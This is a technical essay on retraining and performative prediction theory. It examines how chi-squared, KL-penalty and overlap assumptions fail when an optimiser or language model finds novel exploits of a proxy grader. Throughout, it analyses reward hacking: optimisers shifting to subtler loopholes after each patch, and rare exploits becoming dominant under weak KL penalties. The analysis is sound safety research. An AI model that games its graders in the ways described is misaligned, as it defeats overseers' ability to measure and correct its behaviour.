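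The proof needs a slightly weaker assumption, although the paper does not mention this. For each pair of proxies f and g, it uses chi-squared in only one order, and either order works because the conclusion is symmetric in f and g. A bound on the smaller of the two values would be enough, and it would allow some exploits that add to existing behaviour. For example, if D(g) contains everything in D(f) plus an exploit with probability m, the proof can put D(g) in the denominator. Chi-squared is then m/(1 − m), or about 0.0101 for m = 0.01.

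This relaxation does not help when one exploit replaces another. Suppose each refit catches the current exploit, and the optimiser drops it completely and finds a new one. Each distribution then contains an exploit that the other lacks, so chi-squared is infinite in both orders. In Liu and colleagues' loophole searches, a model moved on to subtler loopholes after each patch, which is close to this pattern.

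The theorem's measure of a change in the proxy, ‖f − g‖², is also a problem. It is an average over the base distribution, so a disagreement about an output outside the base support counts as zero. If two graders agree on every report in the base distribution and disagree only about the exploit, the assumption requires the optimiser to behave identically under both. An optimiser that submits the exploit to the lenient grader but not to the strict one violates this assumption.

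If the exploit's prior probability is tiny but nonzero, the required ε is finite but very large. Suppose the exploit has probability 10⁻⁹ both in the base distribution and under the current grader, and retraining changes the exploit's score by 0.5 and leaves all other scores the same. Then ‖f − g‖² is 0.25 × 10⁻⁹. If the exploit's frequency rises to 0.01 in response, chi-squared is about 100,000, so ε must be at least 4 × 10¹⁴. With M = γ = 1, the contraction factor is then at least 20 million, but it must be below 1.

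### Familiar behaviour cannot disappear either

The bounded norm ratio concerns behaviour that was present in the base distribution. Suppose half the reports in the base distribution are honest and half are padded, and two of the available graders agree on honest reports but differ by 1 on padded ones. Their squared distance over the base distribution is 0.5. If a third grader eliminates padding, their squared distance over the distribution it induces is zero, and no finite C satisfies the assumption. If the third grader only reduces padding to 1% of reports, C must be at least 50, which makes the contraction factor about seven times larger.

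The proof needs to assume shared support because refitting provides no information about outputs that have vanished from the data. Two refitted graders can give nearly the same scores to current reports but different scores to padded ones, which matters if padding returns.

The bounded norm ratio does little to exclude new outputs. If an exploit takes up 1% of the distribution and the familiar reports keep their proportions, C needs to be only 1/0.99, or about 1.01. An induced distribution also has to cover the base distribution only where the available proxies can disagree. The paper notes that the norm ratio is bounded by C if the base density is at most C times every induced density.

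### What the theorem guarantees for neural networks

The 2023 conference version of *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* stated its convergence result without requiring a convex class of functions. An erratum on its first page mentions inaccuracies in the theorem and refers readers to a corrected version. The convexity requirement matters because networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class. For example, averaging the predictions of two networks with six hidden units each may require a network with twelve.

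The corrected theorem has a separate part for such classes, and it covers squared error only. Let r be the earlier factor √(Cε)M/γ, let f* be the stable proxy among all possible functions, and let κ be the largest error with which the available networks can approximate the ideal fits. Then

‖fₜ₊₁ − f*‖ ≤ 2r‖fₜ − f*‖ + (3r + 2C/(γc) + √(C/c)) κ.

The factor that must be below 1 is now 2r, and retraining converges to a neighbourhood of f* instead of a single point. A larger network can reduce κ, which shrinks the neighbourhood. If the ideal fits do not change too abruptly with the input, a large enough network can approximate them as closely as desired.

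The constant c comes from an additional assumption, c‖f − g‖²_h ≤ ‖f − g‖², which bounds the norm ratio in the other direction and does restrict new outputs. If two networks agree on the base distribution but disagree about an exploit that some proxy provokes, the right side is zero and the left side is positive for every c > 0, so the inequality fails. The result for convex classes allows outputs that are absent from the base distribution but appear after every deployment, whereas the result for neural networks allows them only if any two available networks that agree on the base distribution also agree on the new outputs.

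### Why Wasserstein-1 fails under these assumptions

Mofakhami and colleagues also show that they could not simply have kept Wasserstein-1. They construct a case that satisfies a Wasserstein-1 bound and their other assumptions, yet retraining never converges. Each proxy is a straight line,

f_θ(x) = (tanh θ + 2) x/ε,

for inputs x between 0 and 3ε, with a uniform base distribution. The function tanh keeps its value between −1 and 1, so u = tanh θ + 2 lies between 1 and 3. Once the proxy is deployed, every input moves to the single point x = εu. The loss is a parabola in the prediction, with its minimum at 15/4 whatever the true value is.

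Retraining therefore sets the next value u′ so that the prediction at x = εu, which is u′u, equals 15/4. This gives u′ = 15/(4u). Starting from tanh θ = −1/2, where u = 1.5, retraining moves the proxy to tanh θ = 1/2, where u = 2.5, then back again, and the cycle repeats forever. Retraining never settles on the stable proxy at u = √3.75 ≈ 1.94.

The bound holds because the Wasserstein-1 distance between two of the point masses is ε times the difference in tanh θ, while the distance between the proxies is √3 times that difference. With ε = 0.01, the inputs only move back and forth between 0.015 and 0.025. M is 5.25γ and any C above 3 satisfies the norm ratio, so the theorem's formula would give a factor of about 0.91, wrongly implying convergence.

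Reducing ε does not stop the oscillation. The inputs move less, but the lines become steeper in the same proportion, so the refit changes just as much. Perdomo and colleagues rule this out by limiting β, the rate at which the gradient changes with the data. Here β grows like 1/ε, so εβ does not shrink as ε does.

In the example, each proxy places all the data at a single point, and distinct proxies use different points. Their induced distributions therefore have disjoint supports, and the chi-squared divergence between them is infinite, so a chi-squared bound excludes the example. A total variation bound would too, because the distance between any two of these point masses is 1, however similar the proxies are. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) uses a total variation bound to analyze a different training method. The counterexample therefore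 shows that Wasserstein-1 is too weak when the loss gradient may change rapidly with the data, but it doesn't show that convergence requires a divergence that becomes infinite when there are new outputs.

The example also shows that the norm ratio has little to do with support. Each point mass is at an input with probability zero under the uniform base distribution, yet the norm ratio is bounded in both directions. This is because two different lines through the origin have different values at every positive input, so any one such input is enough to tell them apart.

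### Resample-if-Rejected

To show that a chi-squared bound can hold, Mofakhami and colleagues propose a model of strategic behaviour called Resample-if-Rejected. For example, someone might reword a rejected social media post and resubmit it. Resample-if-Rejected first draws an output x from the base distribution, and the system rejects it with probability f(x) + δ, where the prediction f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − δ. If the system rejects x, a fresh draw from the base distribution replaces it, and the system keeps this second draw whatever its score.

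The density after deployment is

p_f(x) = p(x) × (1 − f(x) − δ + R),

where p is the base density and R is the average probability of rejection. Since R lies between δ and 1, the factor in brackets lies between δ and 2 − δ. From these limits the paper derives ε = 1/δ, C = 1/δ and c = 1/(2 − δ).

The Resample-if-Rejected model satisfies the assumptions because every output after deployment was already possible in the base distribution, and each stays less than twice as common as it was there. An exploit with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ stays below 2 × 10⁻⁹, however highly a proxy scores it. The model therefore describes people who try again at random, not an optimiser that searches for the highest score.

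With squared error and labels of 0 or 1 − δ, M is 1 − δ and γ is 1. The contraction factor is then (1 − δ)/δ for a convex class, which is below 1 when δ is above 0.5. For neural networks, the factor is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ is above about 0.67.

| δ | Limits on induced density divided by base density | Factor, convex class | Factor, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 9 | 18 |
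| 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

A large δ means weak feedback. At δ = 0.9 the system rejects at least 90% of first draws regardless of the proxy, and the proxy's scores can change the rejection probability by at most 10 percentage points. For neural networks, the guarantee covers only populations in which no output's frequency differs from its frequency in the base distribution by more than about a third.

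Even then, the neighbourhood around the stable proxy can be large. With its constants filled in, the corrected theorem bounds the eventual distance by about 5κ at δ = 0.9, but by about 45κ at δ = 0.7. Predictions at δ = 0.7 range only from 0 to 0.3, so the bound is informative only if κ, the network's error in approximating the ideal fits, is below about 0.007.

### The credit-scoring experiment

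Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theory on *Give Me Some Credit*, a Kaggle dataset that records 11 features of each loan applicant and whether the applicant defaulted. They divided the features into strategic ones, such as the number of open loans and credit lines, and non-strategic ones, such as monthly income. A rejected applicant kept the non-strategic features and received the strategic features of another applicant chosen at random. The classifier was a two-layer neural network with six hidden units. The theorem assumes that each round of training reaches the exact minimum, but in the experiment they ran gradient descent until two successive losses differed by less than 10⁻⁹.

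The researchers ran the process with δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The theory predicted convergence for 0.7 and 0.9 and made no prediction for 0.1 and 0.4. They report that the results were consistent with this. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units also converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9. Their explanation is that the network is repeatedly trained on the same income with the same label but with random strategic features, so it learns to rely less on the features that applicants can easily change.

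The features and labels are real, but the applicants' reactions come from Resample-if-Rejected. The experiment therefore supports the theorem for a population designed to satisfy it, but provides no evidence that real applicants would behave this way.

The experiment may also violate the proof's assumption that strategic and non-strategic features are independent when applicants resample only some of their features. Income and the number of loans are probably related, and if so, swapping features can create combinations absent from the base distribution. These combinations would appear after every deployment, because the system always rejects at least a share δ of first draws. The induced distributions would then share a support with each other, but not with the base distribution.

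### A sharper rate with the same support requirement

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* removes C from the rate. It changes the sensitivity assumption to

χ²(D(g), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − g‖²_f,

so the distance between the proxies is now an average over D(f) instead of the base distribution. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument then gives

‖f⁺ − g⁺‖_f ≤ (√ε M/γ) ‖f − g‖_f.

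Both sides use the same average, so no conversion factor √C is needed. However, the average depends on f, which changes from round to round, so the inequality cannot simply be applied repeatedly. The paper solves this by letting f be the stable proxy, which retraining leaves unchanged. Each round then multiplies the distance of any other proxy from the stable one by at most √ε M/γ.

This argument works only if a stable proxy exists. The paper proves that one does with Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. The proof of continuity still relies on the norm-ratio assumption in both directions, but C and c no longer affect the speed of convergence. The new guarantee is never weaker than the old one, because a proxy class that satisfies the old assumptions with constants ε and C satisfies the new one with constant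 Cε.

The paper also argues that the new rate is tight, meaning that no better factor follows from the same assumptions. Its example uses normal distributions and understates the chi-squared divergence between them, but a simpler example shows the same thing. Let the proxy predict a single number θ between −0.01 and 0.01, and let the outcome be +1 with probability ½(1 + θ/2) and −1 otherwise. Under squared error, retraining returns the average outcome, θ/2, so the distance to the stable point at zero halves in each round. The theorem's factor is about 0.505, and it approaches 0.5 as the range of θ narrows. The paper also shows that the 2020 theorem's rate is tight, using an example in which each round multiplies θ by exactly εβ/γ.

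For Resample-if-Rejected, the paper claims a smaller sensitivity constant than the 1/δ² that follows from the earlier results, about 2.71 instead of 4 at δ = 0.5. A small example contradicts this. Suppose proxy f predicts 0.5 for 1% of applicants and 0 for everyone else, while proxy g predicts 0 for all of them. The 1% group makes up 0.505% of the population under f and 1% under g. Chi-squared is about 0.00488 and ‖f − g‖²_f is about 0.00126, so ε must be at least 3.86. As the group gets smaller, the smallest possible ε approaches 4, so the general threshold for convergence remains δ above 0.5.

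The proof also still requires shared support, because it divides by p_f. Under the new average, a disagreement about an output that D(f) never produces counts as zero. A proxy can therefore be at distance zero from the stable proxy and still give the maximum score to an exploit that never appears under the stable proxy. This error is harmless in the theorem only because the theorem assumes that nobody will act on that score. The paper's other method, retraining on data from several past rounds, changes the training distribution but keeps the chi-squared assumption.

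## Which other retraining results assume overlapping support?

The chi-squared theorems need shared support because their proofs divide by the density of the data that one proxy induces. Most other guarantees avoid this division by limiting the shift in another way, and a few for randomised models put no limit on the distribution map. Many of these guarantees still need overlap at a later step, when data gathered under one model are used to estimate how a different model would perform.

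### Reinforcement learning with a fixed list of states

In performative reinforcement learning, a policy changes the environment it acts in. Suppose a grader either accepts each report or sends it to an audit. The state is the kind of report, the actions are "accept" and "audit", and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A new policy changes which reports arrive and the reward for each decision.

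Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected number of times that action a is taken in state s, with each later step counting less by a factor γ. Their sensitivity assumption is

‖r_d − r_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖₂ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖₂,

where r_d contains the rewards and P_d the transition probabilities after deployment. These are ordinary Euclidean distances between lists of numbers, so no density ratio appears. If the probability that the next report is an exploit rises from zero to 0.01, and honest and padded reports each lose 0.005, that part of the list moves by only about 0.012.

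However, the exploit must already be on the list. A kind of report that nobody has thought of has no entry in r_d or P_d. Adding a state called "anything else" helps little, because a harmless new template and a forged data set would then get the same reward.

Retraining maximises the total reward minus a penalty (λ/2)‖d‖₂². With S states, it converges to a stable policy if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

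For 100 states and γ = 0.9, the right side is 1.2 × 10⁸ × (2ε_r + 500ε_p). Even if both sensitivities are 0.001, λ must exceed 60 million. If rewards are at most 1, the total reward is at most 10. With four actions per state, the penalty is at least 7.5 million even for the most evenly spread occupancy measure, so the penalty almost entirely determines the policy.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In a simulated grid-world, Mandal and colleagues saw convergence with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, provided the other agents responded smoothly enough. Those agents chose responses using a softmax rule, which gives every available response a positive probability, so the experiments did not include behaviour that had previously been impossible.

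The sensitivity assumption also has a problem with rare states that the paper does not discuss. Suppose exploits have total occupancy q, and two policies differ only in that one accepts every exploit and the other audits every one. If we ignore later effects, their occupancy measures are q√2 apart. If people respond to this difference by shifting the transition probabilities by 0.01, ε_p must be at least 0.01/(q√2), which is about 700,000 for q = 10⁻⁸. The chi-squared theorem has the same problem.

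Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between the policies themselves, which removes this difficulty. But they assume that every state receives at least a fraction D of all discounted visits, under every policy and in every environment. Their algorithm finds the performatively optimal policy if the regulariser's strength, λ, is large enough. When only the rewards respond to the policy, their formula requires a λ that grows like 1/D³. With 100 states, D is at most 0.01, so 1/D³ is at least a million. If an exploit receives a one-in-a-billion share of visits, 1/D³ is at least 10²⁷.

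### Learning from the old policy's log

So far, the learner has known the new environment exactly. In practice it has only a log of what happened under the deployed policy, and Mandal and colleagues add an explicit overlap assumption for this case. For an occupancy measure d, let d̄ be the occupancy measure that the corresponding policy actually has in the environment it induces. Let ρ*_d be the occupancy measure that maximises the regularised objective in that environment. Then there must be a B > 0 such that

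max over (s, a) of |ρ*_d(s, a)/d̄(s, a)| ≤ B for all d.

Any decision the best new policy would make must therefore appear in the log at least 1/B times as often as that policy would make it.

Suppose the deployed policy accepts every report and exploits then become common. The log contains many exploits but no record of what happens when someone audits one. If the best policy would audit them, the ratio of its probability of auditing to the deployed policy's is infinite. Ordinary supervised retraining does not have this problem, because a correctly labelled exploit trains the grader to give the right score whatever score it gave before. In reinforcement learning, the log records only the consequences of the action taken, so overlap can fail even when exploits are common in the data.

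The training objective multiplies each logged sample by the density ratio d(s, a)/d_t(s, a), where d_t is the current occupancy measure. The number of samples the theorem requires grows with B². If the deployed policy audits one exploit in a million, the best policy would audit half of them, and exploits are equally common under both, B is about 500,000. The algorithm in the experiments also prevents the new policy from using any state-action pair more than B times as often as it appears in the log. The new policy therefore never takes an action missing from the log, so if the log contains no audited exploits, the grader continues to accept every exploit.

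*A Tutorial*, a guide to the theory of learning from logged data, distinguishes between assuming that the data cover every policy, which it calls strong and hard to satisfy, and assuming that they cover a single good policy. Mandal and colleagues need only the weaker assumption within each environment, but they need it to hold in every environment that a policy could induce.

### Shared features and slow responses

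*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) replaces the list of states with a list of features. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features, and the sensitivity bound applies to the coefficients. For an ordinary list of S states, this analysis lowers the required λ by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when S = 100 and γ = 0.9.

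The overlap assumption now concerns features as well. Let φ be the feature vector of a state and action, and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ under the deployed policy. The assumption requires E*[φ]ᵀ Σ⁻² E*[φ] ≤ B, where E* is the average under the best policy in the new environment. This can hold even if that policy reaches a state and action that never appeared in the log, provided the logged cases together cover its features. The learner then extrapolates its value.

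This extrapolation is risky for exploits. A report with forged citations may have the same length, layout and number of references as an excellent one, and a linear model would give both the same value. The theorem excludes this case by also assuming that the average features of any two possible occupancy measures differ by at least a fixed positive fraction of the distance between the measures. This assumption fails if an exploit can replace honest reports without changing any feature.

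*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou et al., 2024) drops the assumption that the environment has no memory and lets the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. This dependence on the past must be weak enough for the environment to settle when the policy stays fixed. The distances are still Euclidean. The overlap assumption becomes stricter if the learner deploys each policy for k rounds before retraining, because the occupancy of the best policy for round k's environment must have a bounded ratio to the deployed policy's occupancy in each of the k rounds.

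Suppose k is 3 and users discover an exploit only in the third round. The exploit's occupancy is zero in the first two rounds, so the assumption fails if the best policy's occupancy includes any exploits. Waiting for users to adapt gives a more accurate picture of the final environment, but it also gives them more time to find exploits that are missing from the early data.

### Robust training around an assumed response

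Another approach is to model how people will respond and allow for errors in that model. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) start from an assumed distribution map D(θ) and consider every map whose KL divergence from it is at most ρ for each θ. They then choose the θ with the lowest worst-case loss over these maps. If the true map is in this set, the true loss is at most the worst-case loss.

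The paper notes that its definition "implicitly" requires absolute continuity. Therefore, no finite ρ is large enough to include a true response that puts any mass m > 0 on an exploit to which the assumed map assigns zero probability.

The paper's worst-case formula multiplies the assumed probability of each outcome z by a factor proportional to exp(ℓ(z; θ)/μ), where ℓ is the loss and μ is a positive number that depends on the radius ρ. High-loss outcomes become more likely, but an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. Suppose the assumed map predicts equal numbers of honest and padded reports, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and no exploits, which have a loss of 1. The worst-case loss then cannot exceed 0.3 at any radius. If exploits make up a fraction m of reports and replace the other two kinds equally, the true loss is 0.2 + 0.8m, which is above 0.3 once more than one report in eight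 is an exploit. For m = 0.01 the true loss is 0.208. The worst-case loss reaches that value at a radius of about 0.0032 nats, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be at least as large as the true loss.

Xue and Sun also give a bound for when the set doesn't contain the true map. This bound includes the KL divergence of the true distribution from the nearest distribution in the set, so an exploit makes the bound infinite. However, their proof derives the KL term from total variation, and stopping one step earlier would leave a finite term, equal to 0.01 in the example with m = 0.01.

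The mismatch even occurs in their credit-scoring experiment. The base data give each of 14,878 applicants equal probability. The assumed and true maps move the applicants' strategic features by different multiples of the model's weights, so the two sets of shifted points usually don't overlap. To get finite KL values for choosing the radius, the researchers treated the data as normally distributed. The robust models still reduced the worst-case loss when the assumed response was sufficiently wrong, so the method can help even where its guarantee does not apply.

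Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, use transport distances instead of f-divergences and retrain repeatedly. Their set of distributions can include ones that give probability to outcomes that previously had none. If different kinds of report are one unit apart, a radius of 0.01 is enough to cover exploits in 1% of reports.

Their algorithm replaces the radius with a penalty. For each observed data point ξ, it looks for the point ζ that maximises ℓ(ζ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ζ‖², and then refits the model to these worst-case points. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, ζ can be at most L/(2λ) away from ξ. The paper does not state this limit, but it follows from the formula. In the paper's main experiments λ is at least 30, so no worst-case point is further than L/60 from an observed one. The refitting therefore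 accounts for new outputs near observed ones, but not for distant exploits.

Lowering λ would extend the reach but could prevent convergence. The theorem assumes that the penalty is strong enough to give each data point exactly one worst case. Its contraction factor includes a term that remains even when people don't respond to the model, and with a constant penalty this term grows as λ falls. The theorem also keeps the three conditions of Perdomo and colleagues and requires the set of possible data points to be compact and convex.

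### Estimates for models nobody has deployed

Developers often want to know how people will respond to a model before deploying it. Importance weighting estimates a new model's loss from old data by weighting each sample by its density ratio. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) lists absolute continuity, which it calls overlap, among the conditions for the estimate to be unbiased.

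The old data contain no exploits, and the density ratio is 1 − m for both familiar kinds of report. With the losses used above, the weighted estimate is 0.2(1 − m), while the true loss is 0.2 + 0.8m.

| Share of exploits after deployment | True loss | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| 0.10 | 0.280 | 0.180 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.100 |

The new model looks better as it provokes more exploits. The only warning is that the weights average 1 − m instead of 1. Analysts often rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this warning and makes the estimate 0.2 whatever m is.

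Score-function gradients have a similar problem. They estimate how the average loss changes with θ by averaging ℓ(z) × ∇ ln p_θ(z) over samples from the current distribution p_θ. Suppose the exploit's probability is 10⁻⁹ + θ near θ = 0. The true slope is 0.8, because each extra exploit replaces a report whose average loss is 0.2 with one whose loss is 1. A sample without exploits gives an estimated slope of −0.2, so a developer using it to reduce the loss would raise θ and cause more exploits. Subtracting the average loss first, a standard way to reduce noise, gives an estimate of zero.

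*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. Even if the base model has good coverage, the policy's coverage can become exponentially worse during training. The gradient signal then vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This result concerns slow learning of good answers rather than undetected exploits, but both problems arise because the gradient depends on outputs that the policy almost never samples.

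Performative methods that use importance weights explicitly assume overlapping support. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, estimate a classifier's loss after deployment using only data from before deployment. In their main case, the prediction changes the outcome but not the features. For instance, a pessimistic diagnosis raises a patient's probability of getting worse from p to (1 − a)p + a. If p was zero, the density ratio for getting worse is a/0, but their estimate remains unbiased because it uses the known value of a instead of a ratio. For more general shifts, which can also change the features, they use weights and require the new distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the old one. They also show that learning is impossible if the response can be arbitrary. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*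 (2022) uses weights to adapt predictions to other populations, and defines these weights only for inputs within the original support.

### Retraining on stable signals

Hardt's shared-support assumption still lets the frequencies of features change arbitrarily after deployment. The proof explains why these changes need no limit. Under squared loss, the best prediction at a feature value x is

fₜ₊₁(x) = (αf*(x) + βfₜ(x))/(1 + δ),

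where f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, α and β are the strengths of this signal and of the feedback, and δ is the penalty on large predictions. The class of models contains every square-integrable function, so retraining can fit each x separately. How often x occurs then makes no difference, as long as its probability is positive. An exploit that rises from one in a billion to 12% of reports would ruin a chi-squared bound but leaves this formula unchanged.

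The formula doesn't apply when the probability is exactly zero, because every prediction at x then fits the data equally well. The theorem also requires the exploit's true value to follow the same linear rule as everything else, with the same α and β in the basic version.

The exploit's rarity matters again when the learner trains on samples. Hardt also analyses a version in which the learner takes one gradient step per sample. This version requires the mean square along every direction in feature space to be at least κ after each deployment. If a feature equals 1 for the exploit and 0 for everything else, and the exploit has probability 10⁻⁹, then κ is at most 10⁻⁹ and the guaranteed rate implies on the order of a billion steps. For language models trained partly on their own output, the analysis likewise requires every relevant context to remain in the data.

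### Where each result needs overlap

| Result | Measure of the shift | Overlap assumption | What a novel exploit breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | Wasserstein-1 | None | Nothing if few outputs move or they move a short way; otherwise ε may be too large |
| Mofakhami and colleagues | Chi-squared | Shared support, which the paper acknowledges | No finite ε exists |
| Mandal and colleagues, known environment | Euclidean distance between rewards and between transitions | None stated, but the list of states is fixed | An unlisted exploit has no entry |
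| Mandal and colleagues, logged data | Same | Bounded ratio of best to deployed occupancy | The log may lack the right response to the exploit |
| Mandal and Radanović | Euclidean distance between coefficients | Bounded coverage of features | The features may be new, or the linear model wrong |
| Rank and colleagues | Euclidean, including the previous environment | Bounded ratio in each of k rounds | An exploit found late is missing from earlier rounds |
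| Chen and Huang | Distance between policies | Every state has at least a share D of visits | D is zero or tiny |
| Xue and Sun | KL ball around an assumed map | Absolute continuity, "implicitly" | The true response is outside every ball |
| Wang and colleagues | Wasserstein-1, with a transport penalty | None | A distant exploit is beyond the penalty's reach |
| Kirev and colleagues, general shifts | Known form of response | Absolute continuity | The estimate leaves out the exploit's loss |
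| Hardt | No limit on changes in feature frequencies | Same zero-probability events | The data do not determine the exploit's score |

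## Does training with a KL penalty keep exploits within the support?

The chi-squared theorems assume that behaviour stays within a fixed support and changes only gently when the proxy changes. Language models are commonly trained with a KL penalty, which in the ideal case guarantees the first condition but not the second. The model, or policy, learns to produce outputs with a high proxy reward and is penalised by its KL divergence from the base model it started from. Ideally, this keeps every output within the base model's support, but a rare exploit can still become common, which is enough to ruin the bound.

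### The favourable case

Let π₀(y) be the probability of output y under the base model, and let r(y) be its proxy reward. The policy π maximises

(average of r under π) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact maximiser is

π_r(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, calls this result well established. The stability calculations below are original and do not come from a published paper.

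If rewards are finite, the exponential is always positive, so π_r gives an output positive probability exactly when π₀ does. Policies trained against two different proxies therefore have the same support, and the chi-squared divergence between them has no infinite terms.

Suppose retraining changes the reward from r to r + g. The density ratio of the new policy to the old one is exp(g/β) divided by its own average, so

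χ² = E[exp(2g/β)] / (E[exp(g/β)])² − 1 ≈ Var(g)/β²,

with all averages taken over the old policy. The approximation holds when g is small compared with β at every output. Since a variance never exceeds the mean square, the sensitivity constant ε for such small changes is at most about 1/β². The sharper chi-squared rate, √ε M/γ, is then M/(βγ), which suggests that retraining is stable when β exceeds M/γ.

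For squared error with scores and true values between 0 and 1, M and γ are both 1, so β has to exceed 1. This result is only local, but the theorem needs a bound for every pair of proxies. Since g can vary by at most 2 between outputs, ε is at most exp(4/β)/β² for changes of any size. That gives a full guarantee for β above about 2.35, if the theorem's other conditions hold. With β this large, no output can become more than about 1.5 times as likely as it was under the base model, so the guarantee covers only very weak optimisation.

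### A rare exploit with a large reward

Suppose an exploit has probability 10⁻⁶ under the current policy and β is 0.5. Suppose also that retraining raises the exploit's reward by 5 and leaves all other rewards unchanged. This multiplies the exploit's weight by exp(10), about 22,000, and raises its probability to 0.022/1.022, or about 2.2%. The chi-squared divergence is about 464.

The mean squared change in reward, g², is only 25 × 10⁻⁶ over the old policy, because the change affects one output in a million. ε must therefore be at least 464 / (25 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1.9 × 10⁷. The local approximation gave 4. It fails because g is ten times β at the exploit, even though it is tiny on average.

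| β | Exploit's new probability | Chi-squared | ε required by this change | Local value, 1/β² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0012% | 0.000125 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.022 | 870 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 464 | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 4 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 996,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 16 |

The KL penalty allows this because it is smaller than the reward gained from the exploit. At β = 0.5, the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.19 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.097 units of reward, while the exploit adds 0.108. In general, an exploit with prior probability p makes up about half of all outputs once its reward exceeds the others by β ln(1/p). At β = 0.5, the required advantage is 6.9 for a one-in-a-million exploit and 10.4 for a one-in-a-billion exploit, so making an exploit a thousand times rarer raises the required advantage by only 3.5.

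### How developers use the penalty now

Developers can apply the penalty only where they control the optimiser, so it doesn't constrain loan applicants or people who write reports for a grader. Even for language models, published practice varies a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, found that most papers include a KL term. Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 in their experiments. At that value, the formula multiplies the odds of one output over another by 22,000 for a reward advantage of 0.001, although 6,000 training steps are unlikely to reach such an extreme optimum.

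Several recent projects drop the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets its coefficient to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the policy and the reference model did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs. *RL-PLUS* (2025) considers the constraint unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning should move far from its starting point. By contrast, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses the KL regulariser of Kimi K2.5, a large model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

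Results on whether the penalty stabilises training are also mixed. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a run with a KL coefficient of 0.001 collapsed to zero reward around step 900. The paper suggests that the penalty limits the average deviation but leaves room for a few very large updates. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) instead reports a collapse when the KL term was removed and rewards were sparse. However, the penalty in that experiment kept the policy close to a recent snapshot of itself rather than to a fixed base model.

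Some developers also replace the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes replacing it with a recent policy in long runs when progress stalled and the KL divergence suddenly rose. Under the ideal formula, K such stages against the same reward give a policy proportional to π₀ exp(Kr/β), the same as a single stage with a penalty K times weaker (again an original calculation). With β = 1, the exploit in the table would reach 0.015% after one stage, 2.2% after two and 99.8% after four.

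### Everything is possible, but how unlikely is it?

A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) using probabilities from a softmax function. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a softmax with finite inputs gives every token positive probability, so every finite text that the generation rules permit also has positive probability.

Two policies with the same support can have different supports after truncated sampling. Top-p sampling, a common method, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. If two tokens have probabilities of 94% and 6%, it keeps both. If retraining changes these to 96% and 4%, top-p sampling drops the second token, setting its probability to exactly zero. Chi-squared can then be infinite even though the underlying probabilities hardly changed.

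Without truncation, the important question is how small the exploit's prior probability is, summed over all outputs that use it. The probability of a single long output is not informative enough. A 1,000-token answer in which each token had a 50% chance has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, yet the model may produce similar answers all the time. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) formalizes this practical view by counting a problem as within the base model's support only if the probability of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially with the length of the text. Outside this support, learning may take exponentially many steps.

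Sampling can only put an upper limit on such probabilities. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 attempts all fail, the success probability is below 0.037% with 95% confidence. Successes in a large sample can also mislead. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that when a task has few possible answers, a large enough sample will include some that are right by accident.

### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

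Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new behaviour or only makes existing behaviour more frequent. Most of the experiments study correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, but they are also relevant to exploits because the training algorithm responds only to reward, whether an output earns it by solving the task or by exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

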